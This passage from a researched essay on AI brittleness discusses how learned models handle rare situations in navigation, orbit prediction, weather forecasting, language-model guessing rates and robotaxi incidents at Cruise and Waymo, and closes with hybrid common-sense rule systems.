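| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. If each turn carries a 1 per cent chance of a detour, about 68 per cent of such routes will have none. The shortest-route network succeeded on 69 per cent, so a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. A driver who misses a turn in a grid of streets can normally recover within a few blocks.

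The number of training routes doesn't explain why the random-route network did so much better. The network trained on varying traffic had over ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network but did slightly worse. Random routes contain many pointless turns and recoveries from them, which efficient routes lack. This is an argument for giving a system broader experience rather than a broader set of written assertions.

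Even the network trained on random routes seemed to represent the city inaccurately. To draw the street map its routes implied, Vafa and colleagues had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. They also inserted random errors into correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors could not explain the distortions in the network's map.

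### A good map, badly used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map after all in the random-route network's internal activity. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested, they could tell at least nine times out of ten from this activity when the taxi was there. They could usually also work out which intersection each legal turn led to. When they edited the activity to represent the taxi in a different place, the network generally chose a turn that was right for the new place, so it was using the map to navigate.

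The network's mistakes came from a weak signal for the taxi's current position, which could lead it to confuse the taxi's intersection with another and choose a turn that was legal only at the other one. The signal became weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of those in training but 5.4 per cent of those in the test used to produce the strange map.

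When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of successful trips in the hardest detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent, eliminating about a quarter of the failures. The network's problem was a bit like Cyc's, in that it contained knowledge it did not always use when needed.

The shortest-route network did lack a map. Only 13 per cent of intersections passed the same test of its internal activity, and it completed none of the hardest detour trips, although both networks had looked equally competent on ordinary routes. An engineer might repair the other network by helping it keep track of its position, but would have to retrain the shortest-route network on more varied routes.

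### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind what it predicts. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

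Kepler could also predict orbits very well, by fitting ellipses to them. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which makes the force between two bodies proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. If the network had learned something like it, it should have needed little further training to predict forces.

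Vafa and colleagues gave the network this further training, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found the correct law when they applied it to a simple method that had the true masses and positions. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

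Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the network's design. Its builders had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own label, so at the start of training the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues gave a similar network ordinary coordinates and added small errors to the training data so that it would learn to correct its own errors.

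Given a planet's last 100 positions, this network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. Its internal activity matched the force of gravity almost exactly only when Liu and colleagues limited its input to the last two positions. Two are enough in Newton's theory because they give the planet's location and velocity. By limiting the input, the researchers had therefore built in a small piece of physics.

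The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions, so an engineer who compared the two networks on familiar orbits would have chosen the one that represented forces less accurately. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to work better in situations unlike its training data. This is speculation, but it is plausible. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, the force-based network could calculate the planet's motion from two positions after the collision, while an ellipse fitted to the earlier positions would be wrong.

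These were small networks, each built for a single experiment, so their failures don't establish what today's large language models can do. Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received the planet's positions and ten of the 450 force values, but no hint that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this result is only of historical interest.

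### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasting allows a nearly direct comparison of written and learned knowledge, because programs based on each forecast the same storms. Traditional programs use equations written by physicists to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Learned models are trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a learned model could forecast a storm stronger than any it had trained on. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that normally trains on global weather from 1979 to 2015, and built several versions of it:

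- One version trained on all the data.
- One trained without any moments when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above was active anywhere. This removed a quarter of the data.
- One trained without a randomly chosen quarter of the data, but with all the strong cyclones.
- Two trained without strong cyclones in just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

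Hurricane Lee, one of these storms, strengthened by 85 miles per hour within a day in September 2023. The networks trained on strong cyclones from around the world predicted this rapid strengthening about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts eventually reached Category 5. The networks trained without strong cyclones all predicted that Lee would first weaken, then strengthen only slowly to about Category 3. Results for the other storms were similar. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken.

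All of these networks did about equally well on ordinary weather. They also predicted the cyclones' paths about equally well, since large-scale winds mostly determine the path and such winds are not rare. Routine checks would therefore not have revealed the weakness. Sun and colleagues stress that the forecasts gave no sign of being inaccurate. A forecaster would have seen a moderate storm in the forecast when a devastating one was coming, the same kind of confident error as MYCIN's prescription for cholera.

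The regional versions, which had trained on strong cyclones in other oceans, did better. They correctly forecast that every tested storm in the missing region would strengthen, though they often underestimated how much. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data. Training on strong winter storms outside the tropics, which all the networks had done, did not help. Those storms can have equally low air pressure, but they get their energy in a different way. The networks could apply what they learned in one place to another only when the same mechanism was at work.

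Sun and colleagues also checked whether the networks reproduced a basic physical balance around cyclones, in which the pull towards the low pressure at the centre roughly equals the forces that push the circling air outwards. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, neither the networks trained on all the data nor those trained without strong cyclones reproduced it. The missing balance therefore can't by itself explain why only one group failed.

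The experiment involved one learned model and no physics program. Sun and colleagues expected other learned models to behave similarly because those models are trained in much the same way.

### Record heat, and a dispute over averages

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every point on a global grid, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds for each month between 1979 and 2017. They then collected the cases in 2020 that broke these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so there were far fewer separate events.

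The learned models GraphCast and Fuxi mostly beat the leading European physics model across all the weather of 2020, and a third, Pangu-Weather, beat it on wind but not on temperature. But the physics model was more accurate than all three on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models tended to forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each place had a soft limit that forecasts rarely exceeded.

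They also tended to go wrong on the same events, so comparing their forecasts would often have given no warning.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair. The learned models produce a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, so they do best by forecasting the average of all likely outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 or 40 degrees and the record is 38. The model will forecast 37, which is below the record, even though there is a 50 per cent chance of breaking it. A physics program run once will forecast either 34 or 40, so it will forecast a record half the time.

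Weather services usually avoid this problem by making many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Wessel and colleagues compared such sets of forecasts for 2022 heat over land from two recent learned models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with those from the European physics model. They used the physics model's forecasts both raw and after a standard statistical correction. The table shows how many heat records were hotter than every forecast in the set. The last column is the number of records that occurred divided by the number the forecast probabilities implied, so the ideal value is 1.

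| Model | Records hotter than every forecast | Records that occurred for each one expected, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The statistical correction reduced the physics model's misses to about the learned models' level. This suggests that the model had missed records mostly because its forecasts were too similar to one another, not because its equations failed in extreme heat. But the corrected model forecast too many records. On a standard score for predicting whether a record would occur, WeatherNext 2 was 24 per cent better than the raw physics model, WeatherGen was 21 per cent better, and the corrected physics model was 14 per cent better.

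Wessel and colleagues make a convincing case that a learned model need not fail on record heat. But a reader who relied on a single forecast from one of the older models would still have underestimated the danger. Their study covers only heat in a single year, while Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness for cold and wind.

A local record is also a relatively mild test of a model. On 19 July 2022, London's hottest day, the temperature exceeded all the physics forecasts made three and a half days earlier. But such heat was common in many other places, so global training data included plenty of examples. Similarly, in Sun and colleagues' regional experiments, training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped with those in another, which made these experiments a milder test than removing all the strong cyclones.

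### Two good hurricane seasons

Learned models have also done very well on real hurricanes. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms in 2025 most accurately, followed by the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, which human experts prepare.

In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Michael Lowry found that, up to 6 September 2026, the model had again predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead. It predicted the storms' strength about as accurately as the official forecasts. Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day cyclone forecasts are now as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones.

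*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with the European physics model on 41 storms from 2025. DeepMind's FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better location forecasts for about 90 per cent of the storms. Its advantage was larger around cyclones than in weather overall, the opposite of what we would expect if learned models were good only at ordinary conditions.

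FGN still underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics model came closer to them. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that this is partly because FGN first trained on a historical reconstruction of the weather that makes cyclones' peak winds too weak. Later training on better data did not entirely remove the bias.

These results don't contradict Sun and colleagues' experiment. Current models have trained on many severe hurricanes, and a new one is usually similar in strength to some of them. Two good seasons show that learned models can handle dangerous storms of a familiar kind. Hurricanes stronger than any on record hardly ever occur, so those seasons can't show how the models would forecast one.

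### What physics can tell us about common sense

The equations in a weather program are written knowledge, but they have little in common with Cyc's assertions. There are only a few equations, and the basic ones hold even in a record heatwave, whereas an assertion like "People love their children" is a default rule with many exceptions. A weather program also uses its equations at every step, so it never has to search millions of statements for the relevant one.

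Physics is therefore close to the best case for written knowledge. If the physics model had clearly outperformed the learned models on extreme weather, that would have shown that exact laws can work in conditions nobody has observed before. It would have been much weaker evidence about default rules, which are most likely to fail in unusual conditions. The learned models' recent success doesn't count strongly against Cyc either, because common sense has no archive as thorough as forty years of global weather measurements.

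Learned weather models also rely partly on written knowledge, so comparing them with physics programs doesn't fully separate learned from written knowledge. Most of them begin each forecast with an estimate of the current weather that a physics program helped to produce, and the historical data they train on come partly from a physics program. Without the equations in those programs, the models would have had much poorer data to learn from.

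### Everyday questions and unfamiliar games

Language models are closer to Cyc's subject. The mistakes that Lenat and Marcus collected from 2023 chatbots are out of date, as are the results of a 2024 test by Vafa and colleagues, but the test's design is still useful. The researchers gave language models puzzles about three people and three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine who sat where.

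They then gave each model pairs of puzzles with different clues that left the same seating arrangements possible. A model that had worked out the situation should have accepted the same further statements in both puzzles. More than half the time, the models accepted a statement in one puzzle and rejected it in the other. Ordinary puzzles had not revealed this inconsistency, just as ordinary taxi routes had not revealed the weakness of the network trained on shortest routes.

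A 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found a related weakness. Language models can build a picture of a situation from the text they are given and still fail to use that picture.

The best current models do extremely well in some unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve the problems in them. The model needed fewer actions than OpenAI's benchmark for human players in 96 per cent of the levels. This is strong evidence against LeCun's claim that developers have to train a language model for every situation it may meet.

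Performance in an unfamiliar environment is weaker evidence about everyday brittleness, because the player knows that the environment is unfamiliar and can learn from moves that don't work. A loan application from an 18-year-old with twenty years in the same job looks like any other form, and nothing happens at the time to show that approving it was a mistake, so a system has to notice the problem without being prompted.

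A good test of this would take an ordinary question and change one detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong. A question about antibiotics for an infection could become one about a patient with cholera. Evaluators would compare results on the ordinary and altered versions, and count abstentions separately from wrong answers. An overall average would hide the difference. If a model got 99 per cent of ordinary questions right but only 70 per cent of altered ones, and one question in a hundred was altered, its overall score would be about 98.7 per cent.

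### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from many fields, to measure how often language models guess instead of abstaining. It divides the number of wrong answers a model gave by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The firm calls the result the "hallucination rate", but it is a rate of guessing. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a rate of 10 in 40, or 25 per cent.

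In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates from 4 to 59 per cent for leading models. The table shows how much this difference matters if each model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The last column scores them in the same way as the three invented systems, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for an abstention and −20 for an error.

| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong | Score |
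|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1.6 | 3% | −10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4.4 | 7% | −64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 25% | −360 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 23.6 | 28% | −428 |

A system that declined every question would score −100, and the two models that guess most would score far lower. These scores are only illustrations because the models' real accuracy differs, but small differences in accuracy would not close gaps this large.

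Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and ignores abstentions. On this scale, a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, though DARPA's graders had rewarded guessing even more. In a slightly earlier ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 per cent, and an index of 43, one point behind the leader. These figures imply that it got about 24 per cent of the questions wrong and declined only about 9 per cent, a guessing rate of roughly 73 per cent. Its high accuracy put it near the top even though it usually guessed when it lacked the right answer.

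The best scores have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, only 4 of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13. GPT-6 Astra led the later ranking with 44. The lowest guessing rate in a ranking from the time of GPT-5.5 was 17 per cent, compared with Gemini 4 Argon's 4 per cent in October 2026. These comparisons are rough because the firm has since revised the test.

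A low guessing rate is not enough to make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in the ranking that included GPT-6 Astra, at 1 per cent, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know, which must have been most of the test. The wide range of rates among the leading models suggests that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train their models and what they reward, and that a capable model does not have to guess half the time.

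The test measures only whether a model declines factual questions it can't answer. A model that declines to name an obscure chemical compound is doing what MYCIN did with a bacterium missing from its records. But a model could do this every time and still apply a familiar rule where the rule doesn't hold, as MYCIN did with cholera.

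## Rare and dangerous situations on the road

A chatbot can decline a strange question, but a driverless car that meets a strange situation is already moving and may have only a second or two to respond. Rare events on the road can cause serious harm, and US regulators require companies to report many of their failures. Outsiders can therefore sometimes study, almost second by second, what a system did in a case its builders had not foreseen.

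Much of this evidence concerns robotaxis run by two companies, Cruise and Waymo. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, carried passengers in San Francisco until October 2023 and has since closed. Waymo is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Engineers at both companies combined learned models with written instructions for particular situations, so the cars' failures are evidence about both kinds of knowledge.

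### How a car can give up safely

For a driverless car, graceful degradation means detecting that something is abnormal, slowing down, stopping somewhere safe and getting help. Engineers call the stopped state a "minimal risk condition". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the risk need not be minimal. The term only means a stable stop that makes a crash less likely.

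Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that when a Waymo's software can't determine how to proceed, it automatically contacts remote staff, who give advice but do not take control of the car.

Cruise had a graded plan for trouble, which Cruise (2024) included in a report to a California regulator:

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
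| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of the day |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under stricter limits and returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and stops away from intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

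This is almost a textbook example of graceful degradation, but every row in the table begins with a malfunction. A car can also misinterpret a scene when all its equipment is working, as happened at the start of Cruise's worst crash, and then nothing triggers any of these states.

### A pedestrian disappears

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against her signal walked through the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

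The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, and Koopman later combined its findings with those of Cruise's lawyers. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 s | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 s | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
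| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands about 21 feet in front of the Cruise car |
| −0.25 s | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at about 19 mph |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the car is moving |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

Before the impact, the software lacked some very ordinary knowledge. It had used a learned model to predict where the Nissan and the pedestrian were going, and had checked whether either would get in its own car's way, but not whether they might hit each other. Someone who sees a car heading for a pedestrian expects an accident and knows that the pedestrian could end up almost anywhere.

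A written rule to slow down when the predicted paths of two nearby road users meet could have supplied this knowledge. The system was tracking both road users, so it could have recognised that the rule applied. Exponent calculated that a command to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided it, and the paths had pointed to a collision four seconds before that. Exponent still concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver probably wouldn't have. Koopman, however, thinks the car should have treated the events in the next lane as a warning.

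Predicted paths cross all the time in a busy city, and usually somebody gives way. A car that followed the rule would brake hard each time, which would be tiresome for passengers and might cause crashes behind it.

### The wrong rule for the collision

The car then drove on, which is harder to excuse. Exponent wrote that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and would not have continued without investigating.

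Cruise's engineers had specified how the car should respond to a collision, depending on what it hit, how severe the impact was and which side of the car was hit. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact meant pulling over. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect little more than the pedestrian's raised leg. The software located her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the edge of the lane was labelled wrongly on its map, so it drove on to look for somewhere else to stop.

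By then the software had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the response. Cruise had programmed the system to treat any unidentified object as a possible person unless it was large or a motor vehicle.

So the car followed a written rule but applied it to a false description of the crash. It lacked the everyday knowledge that people still exist when they disappear from view. Someone who was in front of a car a moment ago and can no longer be seen may well be underneath it. Koopman writes that the car behaved as if it had "forgotten" the woman.

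He proposes that after such a collision, a car should not move until the position of everyone it might injure is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under it. This rule would probably have worked where Cruise's failed, because it needs less information. The system hadn't determined which side of the car the pedestrian was on, but it had detected a collision with something that might be a person, which would have been enough to keep the car still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that updated software would have kept the car still.

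Waiting a few seconds would also have let the remote staff help. Koopman suspects the designers were under pressure to clear the road quickly, since earlier robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

The car eventually stopped because the pedestrian's body made one wheel spin differently from the others. The software misclassified this as a mechanical problem that impaired the car's ability to drive, and entered a degraded state meant for malfunctions. Without that error, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

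### Stopping for the bus, then leaving

American drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Nobody had to discover this rule or work out how to express it, because it was already law.

In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus. The next month the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation into a car that had "failed to remain stopped", as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The school district in Austin, Texas, then found more cases in video from its bus cameras. By late January 2026 it had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026).

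In some of the videos described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the Waymo slows or stops for the bus before passing it. In one incident, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

This suggests that the software often recognised that it should stop but not that it should keep waiting. Perhaps it treated the bus as an ordinary obstacle, like a delivery van, which a driver may go around after a pause. That is a guess, but it would be a familiar kind of error, in which a default rule about stationary vehicles overrides an important exception. The software would then have lacked the knowledge that children may still be crossing while a bus has its stop arm out, and that another child may step out from behind it.

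Waymo tried to fix the problem more than once. School Bus Fleet quotes a letter in which the Austin district complained of five violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November 2025 that software updates were in place. Waymo said it had fixed its whole fleet by mid-November, and it formally recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports Waymo's claim that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

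But most of the violations known to NHTSA occurred after that fix. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo has reported no collisions or injuries from the problem.

The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, is separately investigating the Austin violations, including one on 12 January 2026, to determine their probable cause.

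The builders of expert systems also fixed each failure as it came up, and often found that the next case was slightly different. Waymo's fix may have been a written rule, further training or both. Either way, a rule that any teenage driver knows proved hard to apply reliably. The software has to recognize the bus from many angles, detect lights that flash on and off, and keep its conclusion when another vehicle blocks the view.

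### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Drivers are supposed to treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in order of arrival. Waymo's engineers had foreseen this and given the cars the same rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

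In some cases, though, the software sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for an answer. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing with the state regulator that this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests began to far exceed their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

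Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer when, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without help. In more than 96 per cent of these cases the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops were not at dark signals, but even if all of them had been, they would have equalled less than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings.

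Still, these stops did harm. At a city hearing in March, officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars, as Wang reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and at least once emergency staff waited 53 minutes to speak to anyone, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

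Each car responded to uncertainty as a cautious system should, but the same uncertainty affected all of them at once. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, cars hardly have to wait. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour it holds 120 cars and the newest faces a 12-minute wait.

This changes when a car should abstain. With the penalties used earlier for the three invented systems, the penalty for abstaining was 1 unit, and answering was better only if the chance of error was below about 9.5 per cent. If the penalty for abstaining is 5 units because stationary cars are blocking fire engines, the threshold rises to about 29 per cent. A collision at an intersection could be far worse than the 20-unit penalty assumed for an error, so these figures aren't a guide to when a car should cross. But they show that the right amount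 of caution depends partly on how many other cars are also stopping.

The robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS notes that freeing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is hard to do if the system treats each car as independent.

The cars lacked everyday knowledge about power cuts more than about intersections. A person who sees three dark traffic lights in a row and dark shop windows concludes that the power is out and expects the fourth light to be dark too. Waymo's cars requested confirmation separately at each intersection. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and the company's staff could indeed have concluded hours earlier that the power was out.

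Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there need less confirmation. This resembles one of Cyc's microtheories, because the mark determines which assumptions the software uses in a particular place. The blackout still has to be detected, so Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. This is a clever use of abstentions, since requests from many cars about the same thing are good evidence that something unusual is happening.

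Telling a car to stay where it is whenever it is in doubt would also be a brittle rule. It would have been right for Cruise's car in the crash, but during the power cut many of Waymo's cars should have crossed the intersection or at least pulled out of the way. To choose correctly, a system needs some idea of why it is uncertain and how its waiting will affect other people.

### Closed lanes and police officers

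Waymo had similar problems in late 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. The department said three of the robotaxis had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing the traffic behind it.

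Waymo then filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a person directs traffic. It said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, for which it was still developing a remedy.

In all these situations, someone has temporarily changed the rules of the road. Waymo's engineers almost certainly knew that a police officer's instructions override the signals, and that rule is easy to write down. Recognising an instruction is harder. A driver can make sense of a patrol car moving from side to side across a freeway by asking what the officer is trying to achieve, but the car's movements alone might look like erratic driving.

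### How rare is rare?

Detailed accounts of failures can make a system seem more dangerous than it is. Regulators' records include many incidents in which the robotaxi did nothing wrong. In one report from Atlanta, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, another car rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red light.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Only five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. In all five, the car tried to avoid the pedestrian. (Cruise's lawyers had called the October crash the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so the two counts may cover different periods or use different definitions.)

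Austin's school district has reported that vehicles illegally passed school buses thousands of times in a single school year, and officials say human drivers were responsible for the vast majority, according to School Bus Fleet. But there are also far more human drivers. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it encountered a stopped school bus. For Waymo, 23 violations would be a rate of 0.23 per cent if its cars had met 10,000 such buses, but 2.3 per cent if they had met 1,000.

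Waymo could have a much better overall record than human drivers and still be brittle. Crash rates mostly reflect ordinary driving, so a fault that appears only in very unusual circumstances hardly affects them. After the October crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations, and estimated that its fault might recur with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The table shows how likely a fleet would be to encounter such a fault at least once, assuming it occurs at random.

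| Miles driven | If it occurs every 10 million miles | If it occurs every 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 39% | 5% |
| 30 million | 95% | 26% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 300 million | Almost 100% | 95% |

After driving about five million miles, Cruise would more likely than not have seen no sign of the fault. Driving more miles on public roads to find faults that injure people also puts people at risk. Simulation is much safer, and Cruise's simulator worked well enough to estimate the danger once the company knew what to look for. But somebody first has to think of the situation, or have a method for generating situations nobody has thought of. Koopman reports that Cruise's staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash.

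### Thirty-five rules for driving

A few researchers have tried using written common-sense rules to make driving decisions. Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) argue in *AUTO-DISCERN* that developers of self-driving cars rely too much on machine learning. They propose using it only for perception, much as people recognise objects without conscious reasoning, and using written rules to choose the car's actions. Their rules are similar in form to Cyc's, but the system does not use Cyc, so its results do not test Cyc's knowledge.

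AUTO-DISCERN works as follows:

1. Learned models turn camera images and sensor readings into statements, such as that the traffic light is green or that the car is in lane 1.
2. A navigation system supplies an intention, such as turning left.
3. The program looks for an action whose default rule fits the situation.
4. It checks the exceptions. For example, the car may not change to the left lane if something is in the way.
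5. It returns an action and the chain of rules that led to it.

Kothawade and colleagues wrote 35 rules, and thought that human drivers don't use many more. They also show how written knowledge could catch errors in perception. A small piece of tape on a sign can make a learned model read a speed limit of 35 as 85. A rule that caps the speed limit at a reasonable maximum for a city would prevent the car from speeding up. This is a good use of common sense, much like noticing that an 18-year-old can't have held a job for twenty years. It works because the people writing the rule only need to anticipate that a number may be absurd, not that tape could be the cause.

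They write that, in theory, the system will never make a wrong decision as long as the rules and the input are correct, which is a lot to assume. The Cruise car's software misjudged where the pedestrian was, and the car's response to the collision would have been reasonable if that location had been correct.

The tests did not examine this weakness. Kothawade and colleagues tried the rules on invented scenarios and on hand-labelled images from real drives, so the program received an accurate description of each scene. They report that the program chose correctly in every case they tried where a learned system had failed. But they knew about those failures beforehand, and an accurate description makes such cases much easier. The program had not yet driven a car, even in a simulator.

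It was not especially fast either. They planned to process one image a second and to allow half of that time for the rules, but in a test on 24 images, the rules took longer than half a second on six, and the slowest took 0.87 seconds. Faster computers would help, but processing only one image a second is also a problem. At 19 mph a car covers 28 feet in a second, and the pedestrian in San Francisco landed only 21 feet in front of the Cruise car.

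The sample rules also show how easily a set of rules can fail to handle a situation. One allows a right turn at an intersection with traffic lights if the light is green and the path is clear. Another makes the car brake at a four-way intersection without traffic lights if somebody else arrived first. If an intersection's lights have lost power, none of them is green, so neither rule applies unless the system classifies dark lights as no lights. Another rule makes a car behind a slow vehicle change lanes unless the other lanes are blocked, so the car would pass a school bus letting children off if the next lane were clear. Some of the other rules may cover these cases, but only if somebody anticipated them.

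## The case for adding written common sense to learned systems

AUTO-DISCERN used learned models for perception and written rules for decisions. Engineers can also use written knowledge to check a learned system's answers for mistakes. In July 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a language model in this way.

They were candid about why Cyc needed a partner. They wrote that its knowledge was broad and deep but often not broad and deep enough, and that it handled English much less well than the chatbots did. But they thought the chatbots were mostly "remembering and espousing" rather than drawing conclusions. They suggested several ways in which the two could help each other:

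- Each system could play devil's advocate by trying to explain why the opposite of the other's statement might be true.
- Cyc could generate millions or billions of statements that are too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. Developers could then train language models on them.
- A language model could translate English sentences into Cyc's language, CycL, and so supply candidates for new assertions.
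- Cyc could draw conclusions from the last few things said in a conversation, for the language model to put into English.
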